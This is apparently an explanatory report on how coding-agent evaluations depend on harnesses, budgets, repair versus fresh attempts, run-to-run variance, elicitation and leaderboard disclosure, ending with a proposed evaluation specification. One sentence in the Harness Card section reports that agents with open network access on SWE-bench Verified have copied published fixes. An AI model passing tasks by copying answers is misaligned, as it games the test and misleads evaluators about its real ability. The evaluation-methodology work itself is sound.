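GPT-5.5 leads in both columns, by about seven points in the makers' harnesses and four in deepagents. The near tie for Opus 4.8 combines two opposite results. Anthropic's harness trailed deepagents by 9 points on the 61 tasks from software projects and led by 23.7 on the 19 programming-contest tasks. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new experiment to confirm it. With Opus 4.8, deepagents seemed to cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness.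 But 58 runs on the Anthropic account have no usage records, and depending on which harness that spending belongs to, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3.

Ramp, which sells financial software to businesses, found much larger differences when it ran 13 models in their own harnesses and in a generic one whose only tool was the command line. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) lists the three models that lost most in the generic harness and the three that lost least or gained.

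| Model | Own harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

GPT-6.1 Terra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 2.6 points when each model runs in its own harness. In the generic harness, Terra scores 9.8 points lower and Opus 3.4 points higher, so Opus leads by 10.6 points on the same benchmark. The order of Grok 4.7 and Muse Wonder also reverses, which makes two reversals among the 15 pairs.

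All 12 scores are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests that each comes from 500 trials. If so, the gap between two scores has a standard error of about three points. Terra's 2.6-point lead in the makers' harnesses could then easily be due to chance, but Opus's 10.6-point lead in the generic harness is very unlikely to be.

micjm suggests that stronger models need their own harness less. Across the 13 models, a higher score on an index of general ability went with a smaller loss, but the relationship explained only about 30% of the variation and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, 42 and 41, yet Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder 0.8. The maker might matter more than general ability. Two of the three biggest losers come from OpenAI, and both Claude models held up well.

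Ramp's results mostly concern different models from the academic ones, which may explain why the two seem to conflict. The GPT and Grok models lost most in Ramp's test, and Liu and Han, Vats and Golev, and Dan and colleagues included neither family in their comparisons of harnesses. Ramp and Liu and Han agree that Claude Opus 5.5 loses little or nothing in a harness with only a command line. According to figures in R&D World, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored five to seven points lower in mini-SWE-agent, but OpenAI produced the higher number and other test conditions may also have differed.

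GPT-5.5 did as well in deepagents as in OpenAI's harness, but deepagents is a fuller generic harness than Ramp's. GPT models might therefore need better tools than a bare command line, or they might depend on habits learned from training with Codex specifically. Running Terra in OpenCode or Claude Code would help to decide between these explanations, because its score would probably recover there if the problem was missing tools, but only in Codex if the problem was training.

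Ramp has no model of its own in the comparison, so it has little reason to favour one, though the chart brings it publicity. The selection of models matters more when reading the table, because the six rows show the extremes of 13 results and a typical model's loss lies between them.

Which column to use when choosing between Terra and Opus 5.5 depends on how the model will be used. A team that will work in Codex or Claude Code can treat the two as about equal on this test. A team building its own simple harness around a command line has good reason to start with Opus. Ramp and Arjmandi ran each model in its own harness and in one shared harness, which gives both teams the comparison they need. For six models, this takes 12 sets of runs, instead of the 36 needed to run every model in each of the six models' harnesses, but it doesn't show how each model would do in a rival's harness.

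## How should attempts, time and tokens be made equal?

Suppose model A writes one answer to each task, while model B works as an agent for up to twenty steps, with one model call per step. B sees the result of each command before choosing the next. If B solves more tasks, this comparison can't show how much of its lead comes from seeing those results and how much comes from having up to twenty calls, which A could have used to write twenty answers.

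Giving each method the same number of attempts can change a study's conclusion. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, on 378 short Python problems. The model solved 56.6% of them with its first answers. With up to eight retries, it solved 68.8% when it saw its failed program and the test output each time, and 74.9% when it received only the original request again. Retrying with feedback therefore scored 12.2 points higher than a single answer, but about six points lower than retrying without feedback.

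### What to hold equal

Evaluators can give every model the same number of attempts, steps or tokens, or the same amount of money or time. Each choice favors some models and harnesses over others.

| Equal quantity | Who benefits |
|---|---|
| Attempts | Models and agents that do a lot of work within one attempt |
| Steps | Models that write long programs or combine several commands in one step |
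| Tokens | Models that reason briefly, and harnesses that send short instructions |
| Money | Models with low prices, and harnesses that mostly resend cached text |
| Clock time | Models on fast servers, and agents that make several calls at once |

Steps are easy to count, but they differ in size. GPT 5.4 wrote nearly all of its ProgramBench code in one step, while other models spread theirs over many. Some harnesses also let the model hand work to helper agents. Liu and Han capped every harness at 300 steps, but the cap covered only the main conversation and left out any calls by helper agents.

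Counting tokens accounts for the size of each step, but the result depends on which tokens are counted. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four rounds of repair on HumanEval and divided the tokens each model used by the points it gained. Gemini 2.5 Pro looked the most efficient, at 9,500 tokens per point, but that count left out the reasoning text that Gemini models generate before they answer. Including this text raises Pro's total from 162,000 to about 994,000 tokens, or 58,000 per point, which makes it the least efficient of the seven.

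Two agents that use the same number of tokens can also have very different bills, because providers give different discounts on the cached text that an agent resends at every step. According to Liu and Han, the maker of GLM-5.3-Flash charges 28.7% of its normal input price for cached text, and the maker of DeepSeek-V4-Flash charges 3.3%.

Money is often the measure closest to what a buyer cares about, but prices change, and a model that a team runs on its own machines has no list price. Clock time matters to someone waiting for a result, but it also depends on the provider's servers, and a tight time limit can stop a run that has already produced working code.

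A strict cap on attempts, time or tokens can largely determine the result. Liu and Han took finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks and counted a run as failed if it had written more than about 7,900 tokens, the median across three harnesses.

| Harness | Median tokens written | Tasks passed, no cap | Tasks passed, 7,900-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6,400 | 82.7% | 53.5% |
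| OpenCode | 7,300 | 82.9% | 49.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 9,900 | 82.7% | 33.7% |

A three-way tie became a 20-point gap, with the harnesses ranked by how much each led the model to write. Liu and Han conclude that a cap this tight measures token use. It also overstates the effect of a real cap, because the agents did not know about it and could not plan for it. Varying the cap and plotting the score at each level, as Liu and Han also did, is more informative because readers can find the score for their own budget.

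### Repair against fresh attempts

A model that has just failed can use its next call to repair the program or to start again. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared the two. Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote several first programs for each problem, then explained and repaired each one that failed the tests. The paper counted repairs as programs and compared the results with those from the same total number of fresh answers. For example, ten first programs with one repair each make 20 programs, so the right comparison is pass@20.

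By this measure, the gains from repair were small. On APPS, a collection of programming challenges, GPT-4 solved 1.05 times as many problems with ten initial programs and one repair of each as it did with 20 fresh answers. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 fresh answers. Varying the initial programs helped more than repeating repairs, probably because it made at least one nearly correct program more likely. Some gains were larger, with GPT-3.5 solving up to 34% more of the hardest problems when it used repair.

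Olausson and colleagues give two reasons for the small gains from repair. The problems that a model can repair tend to be ones it can also solve by starting again, so fresh answers give much of the same benefit. The models were also poor at explaining their own mistakes. When human programmers explained the bugs to GPT-4 instead, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

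Allowing each method the same number of programs still favours repair, because a repair uses more tokens than a fresh answer. Suppose a task description has 300 tokens, a program has 200 and an error message has 100. A fresh answer takes 500 tokens, 300 to read and 200 to write. A repair takes 800, because the model also reads the failed program and the error. One first answer and four repairs use 3,700 tokens, enough for seven fresh answers. If only the tokens that the model writes count, they use 1,000, enough for five. Olausson and colleagues repeated their comparison counting only the tokens written by the model and found the same overall trends.

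Verma's experiment separates the parts of the feedback. After a failure, the model received the original request alone, or the request with one of three additions:

- the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect
- the failed program and the test output
- the failed program, the test output and an instruction to diagnose the error before rewriting

The table gives the share of problems solved within eight retries.

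| Model | First answer | Request alone | Program and notice | Program and test output | Diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The test output improved results by at most 2.6 points over the bare notice, a difference that chance could explain. Seeing the failed program measurably worsened the two smaller models' results. Verma attributes this to anchoring, meaning that the model stays close to the program it is shown. When the request included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were almost identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% otherwise. Fresh attempts also used the fewest output tokens. The 1.5B model wrote 63,000 tokens with the request alone and 129,000 with the test output.

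The harm from repair shrank as first answers improved, from 13.8 points for a DeepSeek model that solved 20% of the problems with its first answer to 1.9 points for the 7B Qwen model. This makes sense, because staying close to a program does less harm when the program is nearly right. The results show why a study of repair needs fresh attempts as its baseline, but not that repair hurts current leading models, which are far stronger than Verma's.

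*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested even smaller models, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on harder cases. It used 290 combinations of model and task in which eight earlier answers had all failed the visible tests. Each method then had four more attempts and the same limit on output tokens, and a success had to pass hidden tests as well. Fresh attempts succeeded in 26 cases. Showing the model only its failed code succeeded in 8, adding generic comments raised this to 11, and adding facts from the test run raised it to 26. Test results therefore made up for the harm of seeing the failed code but gave no overall advantage over starting again. These counts are small, so the tie does not prove that the two methods are equally good.

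In Arimbur's tests on HumanEval, repair (five attempts with error messages) beat five fresh answers with two larger models, by 93.3% to 90.9% for Llama 3.3 70B and by 89.6% to 86.0% for Llama 4 Scout. The two methods tied with Qwen3 32B, and fresh answers did better with the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B. Repair's leads were only four to six problems out of 164. The fresh answers were also generated with much more randomness than the repairs, which had almost none, so feedback was not the only difference.

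Arimbur also reports that repair used fewer tokens than fresh answers, with 112,000 against 231,000 for Llama 3.3 70B. But the repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, while the other method wrote all five answers to every problem. Llama solved about 83% of the problems on the first attempt, so most of its fresh answers came after a correct one. If it had also stopped at the first success when writing fresh answers, it would have needed roughly 250 answers instead of 820. That would have taken about 70,000 tokens, fewer than repair used, though fresh answers were still slightly less successful.

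Feedback seems to help more in a different kind of task. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write correct, fast kernels, which are small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. In the feedback loop, the model wrote up to five versions in a row, and after each one a second call suggested a repair or a speedup. In the sampling arrangement, the model wrote five versions independently, collected advice on each and then wrote a sixth from all of them. The feedback loop improved on the first version more often than sampling did in nearly every setting.

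Redko and colleagues call the budgets matched because the loop made up to 10 calls and the sampling arrangement 11. The tokens were not matched, and the sampling arrangement's sixth version required the model to read five programs with their results and advice. The scoring favoured the loop, which got credit for a kernel if any of its four later versions improved on the first, while the sampling arrangement was judged only on its sixth version. The experiment did not test the simplest alternative, which is to write ten fresh versions and keep the fastest correct one.

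The feedback loop also worked differently in the two languages tested. CUDA is the usual language for programming Nvidia's graphics processors, and TVM IR is a less common compiler format. The table shows the share of correct kernels for one of the four task groups, the harder kernels with small inputs.

| Model | CUDA, version 1 | CUDA, version 5 | TVM IR, version 1 | TVM IR, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
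| gpt-oss-120b | 33% | 44% | 65% | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6% | 17% | 69% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35% | 56% | 77% | 49% |

Redko and colleagues attribute the decline in TVM IR to the models' weaker knowledge of it, but the task may also have contributed. The model started from a working TVM IR program, which explains the higher first scores. After each correct version, the loop prompted the model for a faster one, which risked breaking the program. A user who kept the best version so far would lose nothing, so the decline is a reason to save earlier versions as well as a warning about unfamiliar languages.

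In these studies, repair becomes more useful as models get better at using error messages. The evidence at equal token counts comes mostly from small or older models and short problems. When a leading agent starts a long task again, it also has to reread the project and repeat hours of work, which none of these experiments measured.

### Choosing among several answers

A model that writes several answers needs a way to pick one. Suppose a model writes five independent answers to a task, each with a 40% chance of being correct. If it submits one at random, it succeeds 40% of the time. If the evaluator uses the hidden tests to pick a correct one, the success rate is pass@5, here 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%.

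With visible tests, the success rate falls in between. Suppose every right answer passes them and they catch three quarters of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 40 are right, and 15 of the 60 wrong ones also pass. If the model submits its first passing answer, that answer is right in 40 of 55 cases, or 73%. At least one of the five answers passes 98% of the time, so the overall success rate is 71%. The gap between 71% and 92% exists only because the evaluator used the scoring tests to choose.

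Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds can raise an agent's score considerably. In *SWE-agent* (2024), GPT-4 solved an average of 17.9% of the tasks on a smaller version of SWE-bench in a single run, and 32.7% at least once in six runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 in the same harness and got almost equal average scores of 34.4% and 34.9%. DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. A leaderboard that listed this figure next to Devstral-2's single-run score would show DeepSWE-preview 18 points ahead.

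Olausson and colleagues, Verma and Arimbur all used the scoring tests to decide when to stop. This raises the scores for both repair and fresh attempts, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either score. Repair also has an advantage because the message from a failed test may reveal the correct output for an input that counts towards the score. Verma points out that this would have helped repair, the method that scored lower.

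### How much scores change by chance

Scores also vary between runs of the same set-up. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses at two levels of randomness, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models' randomness to zero did not remove the variation, partly because the servers that run the models do not always calculate in exactly the same way.

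Small differences early in a run can decide its outcome. In two runs of Qwen3-32B on a Django task, with randomness set to zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens. One run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

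*AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times with the same set-up. The model's overall quality score, out of 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

The share of changed outcomes gives a simple estimate of the error in a comparison. Suppose two agents attempt the same n tasks, and a share d of the tasks has a different outcome for the two. If the agents are equally good, each changed task is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of

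√(d / n)

If 13% of outcomes change, as in Liu and Han's reruns, the standard error is √(0.13 / 45), or about 5.4 percentage points, for their 45 hardest tasks and about 1.7 points for 445 tasks. If 26% change, as happened between models, it is about 7.6 points for 45 tasks and 2.4 points for 445.

A difference usually counts as statistically significant when it is about twice its standard error. With 445 tasks, 13% of which change outcome, that is a little over three percentage points. But a real difference of that size would be significant only about half the time, because chance makes the measured gap smaller as often as larger. Liu and Han calculate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a real difference of about five points four times out of five.

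The formula is too optimistic for 45 tasks. If the two agents' outcomes differ on 13% of tasks, they differ on only about six. The result is just significant if all six favour the same agent (p = 0.03), but not if five favour one agent and one favours the other (p = 0.22). According to Liu and Han, a real difference of 13 points would be detected only about half the time, and at this rate of disagreement even the largest possible difference would be detected less than 80% of the time. A lead of two or three tasks out of 45 is therefore almost no evidence of which agent is better.

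Repeated runs reduce this uncertainty. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of each agent an evaluator needs to detect a real difference four times out of five, given the typical variation in their experiment (a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs):

| Real difference | Runs of each agent on 500 tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 |

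These numbers apply to which agent is better on those 500 tasks. Reruns cannot show whether the result would hold on other tasks, and on ExpertCrowd-SWE the choice of tasks caused most of the uncertainty. An evaluator who wants to generalise to other tasks may do better to spend the money on new ones.

Publishing only the best of several reruns can also inflate a score. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs is on average about 2.3 points above the mean, which is enough to beat an equally good rival that ran once.

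Measuring very small differences is expensive. To detect a one-point difference, an evaluator would need to run each agent 36 times on 500 tasks, for a total of 18,000 attempts per agent. Liu and Han paid about 40 cents per attempt with Claude Opus 5.5 on their hardest tasks. At that price, testing each agent would cost about $7,200.

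## What should a fair comparison specify?

A fair comparison depends on what someone wants to learn from it. Suppose three people test the same two models. The first wants the stronger model for a new harness, the second is choosing a coding product for a company, and the third works on safety and wants to know whether either model could break into a computer network. Giving both models one plain prompt would treat them equally, but the result would be nearly useless to the third person, because an attacker would give the model tools and many tries.

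### Matching the set-up to the purpose

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, contains shared guidance from government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators grade them. Evaluators should always grade every model the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the goal, since they learn little about what a model can do from a prompt that suits it badly.

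The harness builder needs to test both models with the same prompt, tools, budget and machine, and the resulting ranking applies to that harness. The buyer needs to test each product as sold, in the release the company would install, on the kind of work the company does. Vats and Golev recommend choosing the pair of model and harness with the highest pass rate within a limit on tokens or waiting time.

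Conditions that would be unfair when comparing models can be fair when comparing products. Vats and Golev capped two harnesses at 40 turns but not OpenCode, because their test software had no way to cap it. They count such controls as part of the product, which makes sense for a buyer, who would face the same missing control. They also suggest reporting the number of turns in which an agent neither edits a file nor runs a new command, since the user waits through each one. OpenCode averaged about two such turns per task, while Goose averaged 0.2 with one model and 0.3 with the other.

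NIST is drafting a four-stage method that organisations can use to build tests around their own objectives, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

The safety evaluator needs the best conditions for each model, even if that means a different harness and different prompts for each.

### Finding the most a model can do

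Evaluators call this work elicitation. A single answer gives them only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that fails once may still be able to do the task. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists ways to raise that bound, including giving the model a command line, using a harness that guides revision, choosing among several candidate answers, and having several copies of a model criticise each other. It cites research in which such techniques helped as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute.

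An agent's score is also a lower bound on what the model can do. Some models did worse on chip design with tools than without, so an evaluator who tested them only with tools would have underestimated them. METR (2024) recommends running several versions of the model and harness and using the best. At a minimum, the model should be able to reason in writing, run commands and see the output, and continue when a task no longer fits in its context. METR then sorts the remaining failures by how easily somebody could fix them.

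| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious, with a simple fix that works on all tasks | The harness cuts off part of the task instructions | Fixes it and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success |
| Real, with no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept | Tries to improve it on practice tasks, then lets failures on the final tasks stand |
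| Trade-off, with a fix that may do harm elsewhere | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Chooses either treatment |

By these rules, qwen3-coder's failure to write edits that aider could read was probably spurious. On ProgramBench, GPT 5.4 wrote a large block of code at once instead of building and testing it in stages, a practice METR classes as a trade-off.

Counting a failed run as a success is defensible in a safety assessment, where underestimating a model is the more dangerous mistake, but it would mislead a buyer, who has to deal with the failures. METR also warns that the procedure can overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat real failures as spurious. Its guidelines, from March 2024, suggest GPT-4 as a reference model. METR called them reasoned guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are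 improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's researchers have since found the measurement harder.

Evaluators who tune prompts on the tasks used for the final score will overestimate the model. The International Network calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests two to five tasks for exploring, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, but it notes that the absolute number of tasks matters more than the percentages. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, this split leaves about 25 for the final score. If two models get different outcomes on 26% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's study, the gap between their scores then has a standard error of about ten percentage points. If a benchmark is small, it is better to use all of it for the final score and tune on similar tasks from elsewhere.

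The Network's guidance does not cover agent evaluations, although many of its practices apply to them. It refers readers to METR and to a NIST draft that covers agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026. The draft's three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

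No amount of elicitation proves that a model has reached its limit. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally to let another team try to improve it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers state and justify such assumptions, and that many cannot currently be justified. A careful safety report would therefore conclude that a model failed with a certain harness, budget and amount of tuning, not that it is incapable.

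### What leaderboards and model reports disclose

Many agent leaderboards now name the harness. Gorinova and colleagues reproduce nine Terminal-Bench entries for Claude Opus 4.6. Each lists the agent, the organisation behind it, the model and the accuracy, and eight include a margin of error. None shows which release of the agent ran, how much reasoning the model was set to do, or what the runs cost.

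Other rankings hold the harness constant. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard does so across nine benchmarks, and SWE-Bench Pro uses a standard harness for all models. Zhang and colleagues support this practice but say that evaluators rarely disclose the harness. That seems too strong for the large leaderboards, but it better describes the figures in model announcements, which readers compare without knowing whether the harnesses match.

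Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in a public harness and 72–75% in one from its maker, xAI. Vats and Golev cite a case where the difference between harnesses is smaller. Alibaba reported 61.6% for Qwen 3.6 Plus on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 59.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark's own paper reports 52.1% for Opus 4.5 in one harness and 57.8% in another. That 5.7-point difference is more than twice the 2.3-point lead Alibaba reported, so Alibaba's figures can't establish which model is better.

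### Two proposals for fuller disclosure

Zhang and colleagues propose that every submission to an agent benchmark include a "Harness Card". The table lists the card's seven parts, with the entries for the fullest of the three harnesses in their experiment.

| Part | What to disclose | Entry for the fullest harness |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Type of machine, file and network access, time and step limits, how grading starts | SWE-bench's containers, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
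| Tools | Tools and their descriptions, error format, which errors lead to a retry | Tools relevant to the task, short descriptions, structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, how the harness shortens and retrieves earlier text, memory between sessions | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, the five most relevant earlier passages |
| Scheduling | The agent's loop, stopping rules, retries, delegation | Three attempts per failed tool call, return to one of the last three saved states |
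| Observability | Logs, and whether others can audit failures | Full logs, ten saved states |
| Verification | Checks on output, use of tests, detection of repeated actions | Self-checks, full validation of output, detection of anomalies |
| Governance | Permissions, blocked actions, points that need human approval | A list of permitted tools |

The example entry omits network access, which is one of the card's minimum disclosures. The longer specification of the experiment omits it too. This matters because the experiment used SWE-bench Verified, where agents with open network access have copied published fixes.

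The card also has no field for the model's reasoning setting, the machine's memory and processors, the number of runs or the rule for choosing among attempts, all of which affect scores. A card could mention "test execution" without stating whether the agent had seen a grader's verdicts.

Gorinova and colleagues ask for less but fill some of the gaps. They say leaderboards should require the model, the harness version, the dataset version and the environment hash. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, so two teams with the same hash almost certainly have the same container image. The hash does not record how much memory the container received. Their list also omits the reasoning setting, although they note elsewhere in the paper that it can change results under the same model name.

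They also want each submission to include at least one ablation, a repeat with one thing other than the model changed, such as the harness. This would show readers how much of a score depends on the set-up. Each team would need at least one additional set of runs, and a team could choose a change it knows is harmless. A leaderboard's organizers could prevent that by choosing the change themselves.

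Zhang and colleagues have a more demanding version of the same idea. Their smallest valid design runs two models in each of two harnesses, which makes four sets of runs on the same tasks. In their experiment, GPT-5.4 led GLM-5.1 by 2.5 points in the minimal harness, but GLM-5.1 led by 2 points in the full one. The full harness added 13 points to GLM-5.1's score and 8.5 to GPT-5.4's. The interaction between model and harness is the difference between these gains, 4.5 points.

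An interaction is harder to measure than a lead because it is the difference between two differences. If those differences are independent and equally uncertain, the interaction's standard error is about 1.4 times as large as either one's, and measuring it as precisely takes twice as many tasks. The 4.5 points could easily be due to chance.

The protocol asks evaluators to report the variance across harnesses and across models, the ratio between them, the number of rank reversals, and a statistic called partial eta squared:

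SS_interaction / (SS_interaction + SS_error)

SS stands for the sum of squares, a measure of how much variation a source contributes. The result is the interaction's share of the variation left after removing the separate effects of model and harness. Zhang and colleagues warn that this share comes out too high in small designs and that a large value doesn't always come with a change in rank, so they also count the reversals.

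The protocol's requirement to keep stopping rules constant conflicts with the card, which lists them among the things that define a harness. An evaluator can satisfy both only with harnesses built for the experiment. Finished products come with their own stopping rules, so an evaluator can at most give them all the same outer limit on time or money.

Zhang and colleagues also propose three measures of how an agent behaves during a run, but they have not yet calculated them. One is the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and the model receiving a correction. This measure cannot compare a harness that detects problems with one that detects none, because the second would have no delay to measure.

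### A specification to copy

The following specification combines these proposals with the conditions that the two lists omit. The example task is to build a small web server for a library that lends tools. The written description covers two pages and includes rules such as refusing to lend a tool that somebody has already borrowed. These entries stay the same in all three set-ups:

- Question: which of models A and B more often builds a correct server from this description?
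- Models: exact versions, the company serving each one, reasoning setting, randomness and dates of the runs
- Task: version 1.0 of the description, with no published solution
- Grading: 40 hidden tests send requests to the server on a fresh machine and check the replies
- Success: the server passes all 40 tests, and the report also gives the average share passed
- Machine: a container image with its hash, two processor cores, 4 GiB of guaranteed memory and a kill limit of 12 GiB
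- Runs: five per model in each set-up, with a clean machine every time
- Unfinished runs: the evaluator repeats runs that the infrastructure interrupted and grades whatever code exists when any other run reaches a limit
- Records: prompts, full logs, tokens by type, and cost

The set-ups differ as follows. The limits are examples. An evaluator should run a pilot and set limits that very few runs reach.

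| Condition | Single answer | Environment with the model's own tests | Environment with limited verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | A script that extracts the code | One release of mini-SWE-agent | The same release |
| Running code | No | Yes, on a copy of the grading machine | Yes, on a copy of the grading machine |
| Tests during the work | None | Any that the model writes | Any that the model writes, and 20 further hidden tests |
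| Feedback | None | Output of the model's commands | The same, and "pass" or "fail" on the 20 tests |
| Submissions | One | One | Up to three, of which the last counts |
| Limits | 32,000 output tokens | 150 steps, two hours and $5 | The same limits for all three submissions together |
| Network | None | Connection to the model only | Connection to the model only |
| Results | pass@1 | pass@1, cost per success, share of runs that reached a limit | The same, and the success rate of first submissions |

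If model A does better with single answers, the evaluator may conclude that its first drafts are more often correct with this prompt. That is useful to people who copy code from a chat window, but it doesn't show that A would be the better agent. Even a model that fails all five times may be able to build the server, because one misspelt name is enough to fail every test.

If A leads in the second set-up, it more often delivers a correct server, in this harness and within these limits, when nobody supplies the right answers. Of the three set-ups, this is the closest to giving an agent a written description and coming back later. The lead may not carry over to another harness. The improvement over single answers doesn't isolate the value of running code, because the agent also has more steps and tokens. To measure that value, the evaluator can add runs with the same harness and limits in which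 the agent may edit files but not run them.

The third set-up suits a team with reliable private acceptance tests. Its scores are not comparable with those of the second, because the model may submit up to three times. They can instead be compared with pass@3, calculated from the five runs in the second set-up without running anything more. If the third set-up scores lower than that, the verdicts helped less than starting again would have, though three fresh attempts also have three times the budget. The number of servers that pass the 20 verdict tests but fail the 40 scoring tests shows how often a "pass" was misleading.

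This task alone is not enough to rank the models, whatever the set-up. If A succeeds five times and B three times, chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.44). A real comparison needs at least a hundred tasks, all specified in the same way.

The other two purposes require a few changes. A buyer would replace mini-SWE-agent with the actual products, use tasks from the company's own projects and allow network access if its programmers have it. A safety evaluator would tune a harness for each model on separate practice tasks, raise the limits until further increases stopped helping, and report the best result along with the effort it took.

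### A smaller design than full crossing

Testing every model with every harness may cost too much, depending on the tasks. Zhang and colleagues paid $215.79 for their whole experiment, or about 12 cents for each attempt of at most 50 steps. One full run of StaminaBench with GPT-5.5 would cost about $22,700, so testing that one model with six harnesses would cost more than $136,000.

A team that has settled on one harness needs only that column of the results, so much of that money would also buy information it doesn't need. Crossing models with harnesses is worthwhile for someone who wants to claim that one model is better than another in general, and even then, testing in two harnesses can be enough to show that a claim holds in only one.

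Take six models and six harnesses. Full crossing on 300 tasks, with one run each, takes 10,800 attempts. A two-stage design takes 2,100:

1. Run all six models in one shared harness on 100 tasks (600 attempts). Drop any model more than 15 points behind the leader.
2. Run the two finalists in two quite different harnesses on 300 new tasks (1,200 attempts).
3. Repeat one of those four sets with nothing changed (300 attempts) to measure how much the outcomes vary by chance.

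This costs $840 instead of $4,320 at the 40 cents per attempt that Liu and Han paid on their hardest tasks. Each finalist beyond two adds 600 attempts.

The 15-point margin allows for chance and for models that work poorly in the shared harness. The gap between two models on 100 tasks has a standard error of about five points, and the worst-affected models in Ramp's test lost about ten points in a generic harness. The first stage has to use an agent because a wide lead on single answers can disappear once models run their code. The second stage needs new tasks because luck probably raised the leaders' first-stage scores a little.

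In the second stage, running 300 tasks once is better than running 100 tasks three times, for the same number of attempts. In Liu and Han's results, half of the disagreement between two models was no more than reruns produce, and repetition reduces only that half. The standard error of the gap between the two models is about 2.9 points with 300 tasks run once and 4.2 points with 100 tasks run three times.

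With 300 tasks, the evaluator should treat a gap of less than about six points as a tie. If one finalist leads by more than that in both harnesses, the claim holds for those two harnesses and this kind of task. If the order reverses, the report should give both results and no overall winner. The design can still miss a model that does well only in its maker's harness and loses more than 15 points elsewhere. An evaluator who suspects this can also run that model in its maker's harness during the first stage, which adds 100 attempts.
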